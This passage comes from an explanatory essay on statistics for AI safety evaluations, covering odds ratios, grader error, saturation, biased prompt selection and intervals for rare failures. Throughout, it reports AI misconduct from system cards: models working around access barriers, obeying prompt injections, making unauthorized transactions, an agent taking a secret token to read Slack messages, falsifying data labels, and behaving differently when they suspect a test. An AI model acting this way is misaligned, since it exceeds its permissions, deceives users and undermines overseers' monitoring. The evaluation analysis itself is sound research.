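The developer's test fits this equation. If the old model's ability is set at 0, the hard prompts have a difficulty of 1.39, the easy prompts have a difficulty of −2.94, and the new model has an ability of 1.39. When the analyst compares the two models on any one prompt, the difficulty cancels:

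(θ1 − b) − (θ0 − b) = θ1 − θ0

The new model is 1.39 units better on both kinds of prompt, although its failure rate fell by 30 points on one and 3.7 points on the other. You couldn't tell from the failure ratio or the percentage-point difference that the gap in ability was the same. However, the cancellation depends on the assumed curve. In Scanlan's exam example, where scores are normally distributed, the odds ratio changed as the exam became easier.

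Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this approach to language models. Their equation has one more term:

log-odds of success = a × (θ − b)

The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Items with low discrimination are often faulty, and the researchers found many such items with wrong answer labels. They estimated a and b from the results of 102 models on six public benchmarks, such as ARC Challenge and MMLU. With those values fixed, they could place any new model on the ability scale.

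They then adapt the test to the model. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the remaining item that would be most informative at that level. An item's information is a² × p × (1 − p), which is highest when the model fails half the time. An item with the same discrimination that the model fails 0.2% of the time gives less than 1% as much information.

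The researchers tested this on saved versions of six models from different stages of training, comparing it with an earlier method that also selected 50 items per benchmark. The average error in predicting a model's rank on a related benchmark fell from 15.2 places to 8.8, and their measure of noise between successive versions fell from 19.1 to 6.5. The scores also tracked training progress more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86 instead of 0.62, which suggests that the benchmarks had more room to register improvement. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the better predictions to the ability scale and the lower noise to the choice of items.

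These benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, and safety failures may be harder to fit on one scale. A model trained against one family of attacks might resist difficult attacks of that kind but fail against easy ones of another kind, so no single θ would describe it. Even for knowledge and reasoning, Hofmann and colleagues got worse results with one scale for all six benchmarks than with a separate scale for each.

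A developer would also struggle to explain the result to customers, because "1.39 units more robust" means nothing to them. Converting it to an odds ratio gives "75% lower odds of failure", which many customers would read as 75% fewer failures. Failures actually fell by 37.5% on the hard prompts, 74% on the easy ones and 40% overall.

### When 70% fewer sounds like 87% fewer

In the Respecting Warnings test from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, failures were common enough for an odds ratio to mislead badly. Each run is set in a simulated workplace and begins just after the model has hit a barrier, such as an "access denied" error or a content policy. The model fails if it looks for a way around the barrier. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

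- percentage-point difference: 19 − 64 = −45 points
- failure ratio: 0.19 / 0.64 = 0.30, or 70% fewer failures
- odds of failure: 0.64 / 0.36 = 1.78 for Sol and 0.19 / 0.81 = 0.235 for Astra
- odds ratio: 0.235 / 1.78 = 0.13, or 87% lower odds

OpenAI published the two percentages and no odds ratio. But a developer that ran the results through logistic regression would get an odds ratio of 0.13, which its press office could easily report as "87% fewer" failures. A reader who knew Sol's rate and reduced it by 87% would expect Astra to fail about 8% of the time, less than half its actual rate. The same mistake would turn "3.4 times fewer" into "7.6 times fewer".

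Most of the situations in this test were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran it without the safeguards that would probably stop many of the attempts in real use. The company later revised the test, so the 64% and 19% apply only to the original version. These caveats don't affect the gap between the 70% and the 87%, which exists because the first is the reduction in the rate and the second is the reduction in the odds.

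Other results from the same system card show how the gap grows with the baseline.

| Unwanted behaviour | Sol → Astra | Fewer failures | Lower odds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying an indirect prompt injection | 3.77% → 0.21% | 94% | 95% |
| Making unauthorized transactions, without a confirmation policy | 38.0% → 6.8% | 82% | 88% |
| Working around a warning | 64% → 19% | 70% | 87% |
| Engaging with an unapproved message board for AI agents | 84% → 27% | 68% | 93% |

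The message board result is the smallest of the four improvements by failure ratio but the second largest by odds ratio, almost level with prompt injection, even though Astra still engaged with the board in more than a quarter of runs. (Astra never followed the improper instructions posted there, whereas Sol did in 52% of runs.) The odds ratio is so low mainly because Sol succeeded in only 16% of runs, which pushes its odds of failure above 5. The 93% reduction in odds does not measure how much less often the behaviour happens.

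### From the fitted model to a published number

A developer can fit a regression in log-odds and still publish a failure ratio. The developer uses the regression to predict both models' failure rates for each kind of prompt, averages each model's rates over a stated mix of prompts, and divides one average by the other. For the test that was half hard and half easy, the averages are 42.5% and 25.6%, or 40% fewer failures.

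The mix of prompts on a test usually differs from the mix in real use. If hard prompts made up only 10% of actual traffic, the same equation would predict a failure rate of 12.5% for the old model (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 5%) and 6.2% for the new one, or 51% fewer failures. The odds ratio for each kind of prompt is 0.25 in both settings, so the analyst has to fit the regression only once. But the customer needs the 40% or 51% reduction in failures, along with the mix of prompts it assumes.

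Technical readers may still want the odds ratio, for example to combine the result with other studies. The developer should then write "87% lower odds of failure", never "87% less likely to fail", and list the factors in the regression, since leaving one out could change the odds ratio.

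## When the test limits or distorts the ratio

Even a correctly calculated ratio is wrong if the measured failure rates differ from the models' true rates. Grader mistakes and items that are impossible to pass usually make an improvement look smaller than it is. The improvement looks larger than it is if the developer picked prompts that the older model had already failed.

### What a grader's mistakes do to the ratio

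A grader can miss a real failure, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging a good response. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of real failures that it flags. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of good responses that it flags. (Medical papers usually report specificity, which is 1 − f.) Real failures make up a share p of the cases and good responses make up the rest, so

observed failure rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

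Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the new model truly halves the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. The developer will see:

- older model: 0.90 × 2% + 0.01 × 98% = 2.78%
- new model: 0.90 × 1% + 0.01 × 99% = 1.89%

The ratio is 1.89 / 2.78 = 0.68, so the developer would report 32% fewer failures instead of 50%.

The missed failures aren't to blame. With no false alarms, the observed rates would be 1.8% and 0.9%, and the ratio would still be 0.5, because s multiplies both rates. False alarms add almost the same amount to each rate, which pulls the ratio towards 1. The rarer the real failures, the stronger the pull. With the same grader, a true halving looks like this:

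| True failure rate, old → new | Observed failure rate, old → new | Reported cut |
|---|---|---|
| 40% → 20% | 36.6% → 18.8% | 49% |
| 10% → 5% | 9.9% → 5.5% | 45% |
| 2% → 1% | 2.78% → 1.89% | 32% |
| 0.2% → 0.1% | 1.18% → 1.09% | 8% |

Vaccine studies also have this problem. In *Bias in vaccine effectiveness studies of clinically severe outcomes*, Hansen (2024) imagines a vaccine that prevents 95% of hospital stays caused by Covid-19. The disease puts 2,000 of a million unvaccinated people in hospital, and 100 of a million vaccinated people. But hospital records also include infected people who are there for other reasons, 1,960 unvaccinated and 398 vaccinated. A researcher who counts all the infected patients would estimate that the vaccine prevents 87.4% of stays. If the disease were ten times milder, the estimate would fall to 81.3%, although the vaccine would still prevent 95% of the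 stays caused by Covid-19.

In simulations reported in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, a false-alarm rate of 1% made the typical odds ratio 8% to 38% too high, depending on the scenario. With no false alarms and equal sensitivity in both groups, the typical error was at most 3%.

Hansen therefore advises researchers to define outcomes so as to minimize false cases rather than missed ones. The advice also suits a developer who mainly wants an accurate ratio, but not one who wants to know how often the model fails or who needs to catch every dangerous response.

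Rearranging the formula gives

observed failure rate = f + (s − f) × p

If the grader is better than chance (s is larger than f), the observed rate can't be lower than the false-alarm rate. GPT-6 Astra's observed rate on indirect prompt injection was 0.21%, so OpenAI's grader wrongly flagged at most 0.21% of good responses. If the grader had the same error rates on GPT-5.6 Sol, the true reduction was at least the reported 94%. For example, if the false-alarm rate was 0.1%, the true reduction was 97%.

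The formula also shows that grading errors distort the percentage-point difference less than the ratio. Subtracting one observed rate from the other gives the true difference multiplied by s − f. In the example, the grader shrinks every difference to 89% of its true size, whatever the baseline.

False alarms distort results most in tests that give the attacker many attempts and count the model as failing if any one succeeds. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of good responses at random, a model that never fails will appear to fail 63% of tests with 100 attempts each. OpenAI acknowledged a version of this problem in its August update on GPT-5.6. It expected results to vary more when the attacker has many attempts, because both the model and the grader have to be robust in every scenario.

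### Correcting the observed rates

Solving the formula for p gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

p = (observed failure rate − f) / (s − f)

For the older model in the example, this is (2.78% − 1%) / 0.89 = 2%, the true rate. If the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on both models, s − f cancels from the failure ratio:

p1 / p0 = (observed1 − f) / (observed0 − f) = 0.89 / 1.78 = 0.5

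The developer then needs only a precise estimate of the false-alarm rate, f. An estimate of 0.5% would give a corrected cut of 39%, and an estimate of 1.5% would give 70%.

The correction can be unreliable when the false-alarm rate is estimated from a small sample. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. In an earlier study of the same kind of test, 1 of 32 uninfected people had tested positive, a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Correcting for that rate lowered the estimated share with HIV to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. If 2 of the 32 had tested positive, the corrected share would have been negative.

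AI developers can measure s and f by asking people to label a calibration set, a sample of responses that the AI grader has also judged. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Rogan–Gladen correction to AI graders, with a confidence interval that covers uncertainty from both the test and the calibration set. It also derives an approximate rule for dividing the human labels between good responses and failures. For the older model in the example, the rule implies about 11 good responses for every failure, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate.

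They tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. The correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models. But none of the seven graders they examined there was accurate enough to beat simply using the same number of human labels on the test itself, without an AI grader. AI graders have the greatest advantage when models fail about half the time. By their formula, a grader that is right 95% of the time on both good and bad responses beats human labelling only if the true failure rate is between about 6% and 94%, and many safety tests have failure rates outside that range.

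The correction assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the calibration set as on the test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from different reviewers were similar, and estimated GPT-5.4's error rates from 164 pairs. The model wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs, and the correction assumes that this rate holds across all 65,704 pairs in the study.

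Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction is not biased by a difference in the share of failures between the calibration set and the test. That is an advantage over prediction-powered inference, a newer method that adds the average gap between human and AI labels to the observed rate. However, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared Rogan–Gladen with a refined version of prediction-powered inference, and Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that the refined version gave more precise estimates.

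### A grader that treats the models differently

A difference in false-alarm rates between the two models can create the appearance of an improvement, whereas equal rates can only hide one. Suppose both models truly fail 1% of the time, but the grader wrongly flags 1% of the older model's good responses and 0.5% of the new model's, perhaps because the new model words its refusals more clearly. If the grader catches 90% of real failures for both models, the observed rates are 1.89% and 1.40%, and the developer would report 26% fewer failures.

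Fiedler found a case in which a difference of this kind reversed the result. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. When Mistral Large graded the answers, Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using one calibration set for both models, widened this apparent gap to 33 points. The grader was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, with an s − f of 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

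A refined form of prediction-powered inference, with separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler advises reporting the grader's error rates for each model and weakening the claim if they differ. That may not be enough when two models are nearly tied. On maths questions, the grader's quality did not clearly differ between the models, yet both the raw scores and the shared correction put Gemma behind when it was 0.3 points ahead.

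Graders may also favour their own answers. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models that handle images and text graded their own and each other's conversations. The average score ranged from 0.404 to 0.720 depending on the grader, a spread about as wide as the gap between the best and worst models. All eleven favoured themselves, by 0.5 to 12.9 points, and the weakest model did so the most.

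*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) found no such bias in three stronger graders, which scored about 450 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 rated Claude models 0.34 points higher than other models, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also rated them higher, by 0.39 and 0.35 points. Self-preference may therefore be mostly a problem with weak graders. Graders differ in leniency, which is a good reason to rescore both models with the same grader instead of taking the older model's rate from an earlier system card.

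People can check a grader's flags, but they have to check both models' flags in the same way. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that on an automated test of text safety, the new model's violation rate was 1.17 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.6 Flash's. Reviewers at the company read the flagged content and concluded that the losses were "overwhelmingly either a) false positives or b) not egregious". The model card doesn't give the number of each, which matters because a mild policy violation is still a failure.

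False positives also can't explain the increase if they were equally common for both models, because subtracting one rate from the other removes them. They would explain it only if the grader raised more false alarms about the new model, or if the increase was due to chance. To find out, the company would have to review a sample of flagged responses from each model, as well as a sample of unflagged responses to look for failures the grader missed.

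### Tests that no model can fully pass

A test can also contain false alarms of its own. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly fails the item every time. Let e be the share of faulty items, and suppose that both models fail all of them. Then

observed failure rate = e + (1 − e) × p

where p is the failure rate on the sound items. Suppose 3% of the items are faulty, and the new model cuts p from 2% to 0.5%. The observed failure rates are 4.94% and 3.49%, so the developer would report 29% fewer failures, although the new model removed 75% of the failures it could have avoided. The highest attainable score on this test is 97%, and a ratio calculated against 100% counts the unavoidable 3% as failures of both models.

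Ambiguous items have a similar effect. If careful people would split evenly over the right response to 4% of the prompts, even an ideal model would fail about 2% of the test. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that every task has a reliability ceiling, which depends on how much of the uncertainty about the right output a model could resolve from its input. Extra context can raise the ceiling for some tasks, but not where the right answer is a matter of taste. Majumdar compared benchmarks and found that the best models clustered near 100% on some maths tests, but well below the maximum on most writing tests. That fits the theory, though inconsistent graders could produce the same pattern.

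Subtracting e from both observed rates gives the correct ratio only if the developer knows e. In the example, guessing 2.5% would give a 60% cut, and guessing 3.3% would give an 89% cut. The worst guess is to treat the best score so far as the ceiling, because if the new model holds that score, its corrected failure rate is zero by definition, and the developer could announce "100% fewer failures" after any improvement. It is safer to have reviewers check the items without knowing which model failed them, remove the faulty items, and score both models again on the rest.

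The formula also assumes that no model passes a faulty item. A model can pass one by memorizing the wrong answer, and a higher score then suggests a problem with the test. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. OpenAI had reported that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions, and that scores increasingly depended on what models had seen in training.

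### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are near the highest any model has reached. To find out how common this is, they collected benchmarks from 61 reports by major AI developers, added other widely cited ones, and selected 60 that were text-only and had usable leaderboards. A team of 23 researchers then recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and other properties.

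The study's saturation index compares the gap between the best score, s1, and the fifth-best, s5, with the uncertainty in that gap:

R = (s1 − s5) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

where SE is the standard error of the gap, roughly the size of difference that chance alone would produce. The index is 1 if the scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study counts as high saturation, and 14 of those had at least 0.9.

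The index can be high even when the failure rates are distinguishable. To stop the largest benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of items with its square root when calculating the standard error, so a test with 1,000 items is treated as if it had about 32. Suppose the best model fails 1% of such a test and the fifth-best fails 3%. The index is 0.72, or high saturation, although one model fails three times as often as the other. With the full 1,000 items in the formula, the index would be below 0.0001. Changing this setting left the order of the 60 benchmarks much the same, but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation category, out of the five the study uses. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the count of 29.

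Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although the age trend alone wasn't statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated. Keeping the test items private made no visible difference, but only four benchmarks were private. Most of the benchmarks test capabilities such as reasoning and coding, so saturation could be more or less common among safety tests.

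### Comparing models after saturation

OpenAI usually responds to saturation by changing the test. In the GPT-5 system card in 2025, OpenAI wrote that its standard test for disallowed content was relatively saturated and no longer useful for detecting small changes. It later added Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations based on real use. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retired two older prompt injection tests, one for connectors and one for search and function calls, because recent models had saturated them. It had reported both types of test for GPT-5.6 a month earlier.

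A ceiling can be far below 100%. HealthBench grades health conversations against doctors' criteria, and OpenAI thinks it is "approaching a noise ceiling" for the strongest models, even though Astra scored only 58.3 out of 100 and Sol 57.0. OpenAI's evidence is that gains on a newer version, HealthBench Professional, have predicted gains on its other tests much better than gains on HealthBench have. These scores aren't success rates, but if you treat the missing points as failures, Astra lost 3% fewer points than Sol against a maximum of 100, 16% fewer against a ceiling of 65, and 43% fewer against a ceiling of 60. OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of the ceiling, so no relative claim based on HealthBench means much.

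Models that all pass an item may still differ in how they pass it. Researchers from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations used this idea in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). They kept only the items that the three strongest earlier models had all answered correctly, had AI judges compare pairs of correct solutions, and used the comparisons to predict how capable newer models were on harder items. Their predictions had an average squared error 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline that used only the saturated scores and gave every new model the same prediction.

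The method failed when a new kind of model appeared. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, and on maths and science the predictions did no better than the baseline in four of ten periods. The study predicts capability, so nobody yet knows whether transcripts of safe responses can reveal which model is more likely to fail on a harder attack. Even if they can, they would yield a ranking or an ability score, so the developer would still need a harder test to claim "40% fewer failures".

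### Prompts that the older model failed

Developers often build harder tests from prompts that an older model failed. Suppose models A and B are equally good: each fails 100 of 1,000 prompts, and about 33 of those failures are on the same prompts. How the two models compare on the harder test then depends on which prompts the developer keeps.

| Prompts in the test | A fails | B fails | Apparent result |
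|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) | No difference |
| The 100 that A failed | 100 (100%) | 33 (33%) | B fails 67% less often |
| The 100 that B failed | 33 (33%) | 100 (100%) | A fails 67% less often |
| The 167 that either failed | 100 (60%) | 100 (60%) | No difference |

If A is the older model, a developer can claim that B is 67% safer by testing on A's failures, and a rival could claim the same for A by testing on B's failures.

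Part of this effect is regression to the mean. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so some of the failures in the collection were bad luck and won't happen again. Suppose that A always fails 40 of the 1,000 prompts, fails 600 others one time in ten, and never fails the rest. In one run, A fails about 40 + 60 = 100 prompts. If the developer runs A again on those 100, A fails the same 40 but only about 6 of the other 60. The failure rate on those prompts falls by about 54% even though the model hasn't changed.

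The developer can remove that part by running the older model again and using the new result as the baseline. The test is still unfair, because the prompts concentrate on the older model's lasting weaknesses and leave out most of the newer model's. In the example, A now fails 46 of the 100 prompts and B fails 33, so B still appears to fail 28% less often.

OpenAI says that it builds tests this way. The Production Benchmarks and the mental health conversations for Astra are "built around cases in which our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses". In another test, AI attackers wrote a fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and the system card says this is why lower refusal rates are expected for GPT-5.5 and Sol. A test of factual errors uses conversations in which users had reported mistakes by earlier models. One of its measures is whether the new model repeats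 the exact mistake the user reported, which puts the earlier model at a severe disadvantage.

The company warns that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary use. But it also says it includes earlier models' scores on the Production Benchmarks to "shed light on relative performance", and this kind of selection distorts relative performance.

The distortion is sometimes small. In its August update, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna on conversations that users had flagged and on a set that it describes as representative of fact-heavy ChatGPT use. On both sets, the factual error rate was lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's by roughly 60% for Sol and roughly 30% for Luna. If the flagged set had been heavily biased against GPT-5.5 Instant, it should have shown a larger reduction than the representative set did. One possible reason it didn't is that users had flagged the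 mistakes of several earlier models, so the set may not have concentrated on GPT-5.5 Instant's weaknesses.

### Choosing prompts that are fair to both models

The simplest remedy is to use fresh prompts, written or sampled without knowledge of how either model responds. For attacks, this can mean letting the attacker work against each model separately, as in OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test, where attackers adapt to each model's answers. For half of its fixed jailbreak prompts, OpenAI also kept the attackers out of training. This shows whether the new model merely learned to resist particular attackers, but the prompts can still be biased if the attackers aimed them at older models.

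Another remedy is to collect every prompt that either model failed, as in the last row of the table. The failure ratio on this set is exactly the same as on the full 1,000 prompts, but the percentage-point difference and the success ratio change because the set leaves out the prompts that both models passed. Running the models again would also change the failure ratio, since each would repeat only some of its failures. This remedy saves no computing, because the developer first has to run both models on all the prompts. It does save human work if the AI grader rarely misses a failure, because people can check 167 prompts instead of 1,000. The set is biased in favour of any third model until the developer adds that model's failures too.

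A held-out random sample of real requests is the best check on the other two. The developer sets it aside before training and never adds or removes prompts because of a model's results. OpenAI's simulation of Astra's deployment inside the company comes close to this. It used 54,218 past coding tasks with at least one tool call, which OpenAI chose because it could reconstruct them, not because a model had failed them. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, a smaller reduction than the 68% to 82% on three of the adversarial tests described earlier. Selection could explain the difference by having inflated the adversarial figures, but the tests also measured different behaviour.

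Random samples contain few failures, so they have to be large for the ratio to be precise. A developer who can't test that many prompts can still publish the result from prompts the older model failed, provided they say how the prompts were chosen, for example "on prompts that the previous model had failed, the new model fails 67% less often".

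## How certain a ratio is when failures are few

OpenAI reported 53% fewer serious flags for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulated deployment across 54,218 coding tasks. That figure comes from only 107 flags, 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. Counts this small would probably differ on another set of tasks, so a reader needs to know how far off the 53% could be.

### Replaying real tasks with two models

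The tasks were past requests by OpenAI employees to Codex, the company's coding agent. For each one, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation fixed and had each model write a new final turn.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that that turn can include many commands, and that an unreleased model running them on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Another AI model therefore simulated the tools. It wrote plausible responses and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace. To check the realism, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol the original turn and Astra's replay and asked which was real. Sol picked the replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

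An AI monitor then read each model's reasoning and rated the turn's severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behavior a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. In one case, an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or higher (0.063% of tasks), and Sol received 73 (0.135%).

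A model may behave better than usual when it suspects it is being tested. Astra's reasoning mentioned this suspicion in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, so OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks where either model had mentioned it. Astra then had about 57% fewer flags than Sol, up from 53%. The gap should have shrunk if these suspicions had produced Astra's advantage. The slight increase doesn't mean much, because four percentage points of Sol's 73 flags is only about three flags. The check can't detect suspicions that a model never wrote down.

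### An interval for the ratio

When failures are rare and independent, a count varies from one sample to the next by about its own square root. For Sol's 73 flags that is 8.5, or 12% of the count, and for Astra's 34 it is 5.8, or 17%. On the log scale, the variance of each count is roughly 1 divided by the count, and the variances add:

- log of the failure ratio: ln(34 / 73) = −0.764
- standard error: √(1/34 + 1/73) = 0.208
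- 95% interval on the log scale: −0.764 ± 1.96 × 0.208, or −1.171 to −0.357
- converted back: e^−1.171 = 0.31 to e^−0.357 = 0.70

The failure ratio is 0.47 with a 95% interval of 0.31 to 0.70, so the result is compatible with anything from 30% to 69% fewer serious flags. (The full formula also subtracts 1/54,218 for each model under the square root, which makes no visible difference here but does on small tests.) Some improvement is well supported. "Half as many" is a fair summary, but "53% fewer" suggests more precision than the data have.

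The width of the interval depends almost entirely on the number of flags. On the same 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged Astra at severity 1 or 2 on 13.62% and Sol on 19.46%. Astra therefore had 30% fewer flags, and the interval is only 28% to 32% because the comparison is based on thousands of flags.

Small counts also make it hard to rank improvements. OpenAI later ran the same kind of replay for GPT-6 Sol, a sibling of Astra, and reported 36% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol (42 against 66, in 50,319 tasks). The interval runs from 6% to 57% fewer. Astra's flag rate was 25% lower than GPT-6 Sol's, but the interval runs from 52% lower to 18% higher, so Astra's larger reduction (53%) isn't enough to conclude that it is the safer of the two new models.

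These intervals account only for chance in which tasks were sampled and how the models responded. They leave out errors by the monitor and the simulator, which can be larger. Williams and colleagues used replays of ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release. For one behaviour, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the real environment. Such an error, like a grader's missed failures, cancels from the ratio only if it multiplies both models' rates by the same factor.

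### Using the overlap between the models

Both models worked on the same tasks, and some tasks may have tempted both. Let a be the number of tasks flagged for both models, b the number flagged only for the new one and c the number flagged only for the old one. The totals are n1 = a + b and n0 = a + c. Shared flags make the two counts rise and fall together, which reduces the variance of the log ratio:

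1/n1 + 1/n0 − 2a / (n1 × n0) = (b + c) / (n1 × n0)

Only the tasks on which the models differ contribute to the numerator. If Astra and Sol had 20 flagged tasks in common, b would be 14 and c 53. The variance would be 67 / (34 × 73) = 0.027, and the standard error would fall from 0.208 to 0.164.

| Tasks flagged for both models | b + c | 95% interval for the failure ratio | Reduction in flags |
|---|---|---|---|
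| 0 | 107 | 0.31 to 0.70 | 30% to 69% |
| 20 | 67 | 0.34 to 0.64 | 36% to 66% |
| 34 (the maximum) | 39 | 0.36 to 0.60 | 40% to 64% |

If the two models' flags were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 34 × 73 / 54,218, or about 0.05 tasks. Treating the models as independent samples is therefore practically the same as assuming no overlap, and it gives the widest interval in the table. OpenAI's text gives neither an interval nor the overlap, which is the one extra number readers would need to calculate a narrower interval.

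Statisticians have recommended paired comparisons of language models for some time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, called the gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra test questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows that pairing can let evaluators detect differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison could. The gain is largest when the models tend to fail on the same prompts. Averaging several answers per prompt can increase it by removing some of the randomness.

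### When a model never fails

OpenAI's system card also includes tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo then did 20,000 control runs in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, and Astra produced no false labels.

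At a true failure rate of p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n, as with repeated attacks. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that the data don't rule out at the usual standard:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. For Apollo's control runs, this is 3 / 20,000 = 0.015%, so Astra could still falsify labels about once in 6,700 such runs.

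A useful claim of improvement has to depend on how many runs there were. The control runs had no failures, so the ratio of their failure rate to that of the first 10,000 runs is zero, which someone could advertise as "infinitely safer". Twenty control runs without a failure would have given the same ratio, but at a failure rate of 0.17%, twenty runs have a 97% chance of no failures even without any improvement. Suppose the explanation had cut the failure rate by exactly 90%. Because Apollo did twice as many control runs as first runs, the control runs would then have produced one in six of all failures, on average. The chance that none of the 17 failures came from the control runs would be (5/6)^17, or 4.5%. Apollo's data therefore support a claim of "at least 90% fewer failures".

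Some analysts instead add a small amount to each count to make a ratio calculable, which is called a continuity correction. Williams and colleagues estimate each rate as (K + ½) / (N + 1), where K is the number of failures and N the number of cases. For Apollo's counts this gives 0.0025% and 0.175%, or "70 times fewer". Another common version, (K + 1) / (N + 2), gives "36 times fewer". The multiple depends mainly on the constant and on the number of runs without a failure, so it shouldn't appear in a headline. The correction is still useful for keeping zeros from breaking a calculation across many categories, which is why Williams and colleagues use it.

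A Bayesian interval handles zero counts with a more explicit assumption. The analyst starts with a range of failure rates that seemed plausible before the test, updates it with the counts, and reports the range that contains the true value with 95% probability. If every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible at first, Apollo's counts give a failure ratio between 0.0007 and 0.11, which means a failure rate 9 to 1,400 times lower. The data support the 9 well, but the 1,400 depends heavily on the starting assumption.

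If both models score zero, the test can't compare them. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs per model typically produce no failures, which puts an upper limit on each model's failure rate but doesn't show whether fine-tuning made failures rarer. It proposes making failures more common by reversing the change that fine-tuning made to the model's output probabilities, then extrapolating back to the actual failure rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any fixed scoring rule and maximum number of trials, there is a failure rate below which a clean result can't be informative evidence of safety. For example, a test with 10,000 independent prompts finds no failures 99% of the time for a model that fails once per million prompts, and 90% of the time for one that fails ten times as often.

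The rule of three also accounts only for chance. Apollo found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

### Why a symmetric margin fails near 100%

Developers who publish a margin of error usually write it as a success rate plus or minus some amount. The standard formula, which Miller recommends for tests with many questions, is

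success rate ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra worked on simulated cybersecurity challenges whose instructions ruled out internet access. It went out of bounds in 2 of 500 samples, a success rate of 99.6%. The formula gives a margin of 0.55 points, so the interval runs from 99.05% to 100.15%, an impossible upper limit. With no failures, the formula would give "100% ± 0%", which wrongly implies certainty.

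Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulated results to test the formula, which is based on the central limit theorem (CLT). With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that stays between 0% and 100% and is wider on the side away from the nearer limit. A test with 2 failures in 500 has a 99.6% success rate, but that figure alone doesn't show how uncertain the failure rate is. The Wilson interval for the failure rate is 0.11% to 1.45%, so its upper end is 13 times its lower end.

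An error of half a percentage point can greatly change a ratio of failure rates. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 samples. The explicit ban cut that rate by 97%, with an interval of 86% to 99% by the log method. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from having only 2 failures under the ban.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

A developer can estimate before a test how many prompts it needs. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that if the improvement is real, the test has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. For separate samples of equal size,

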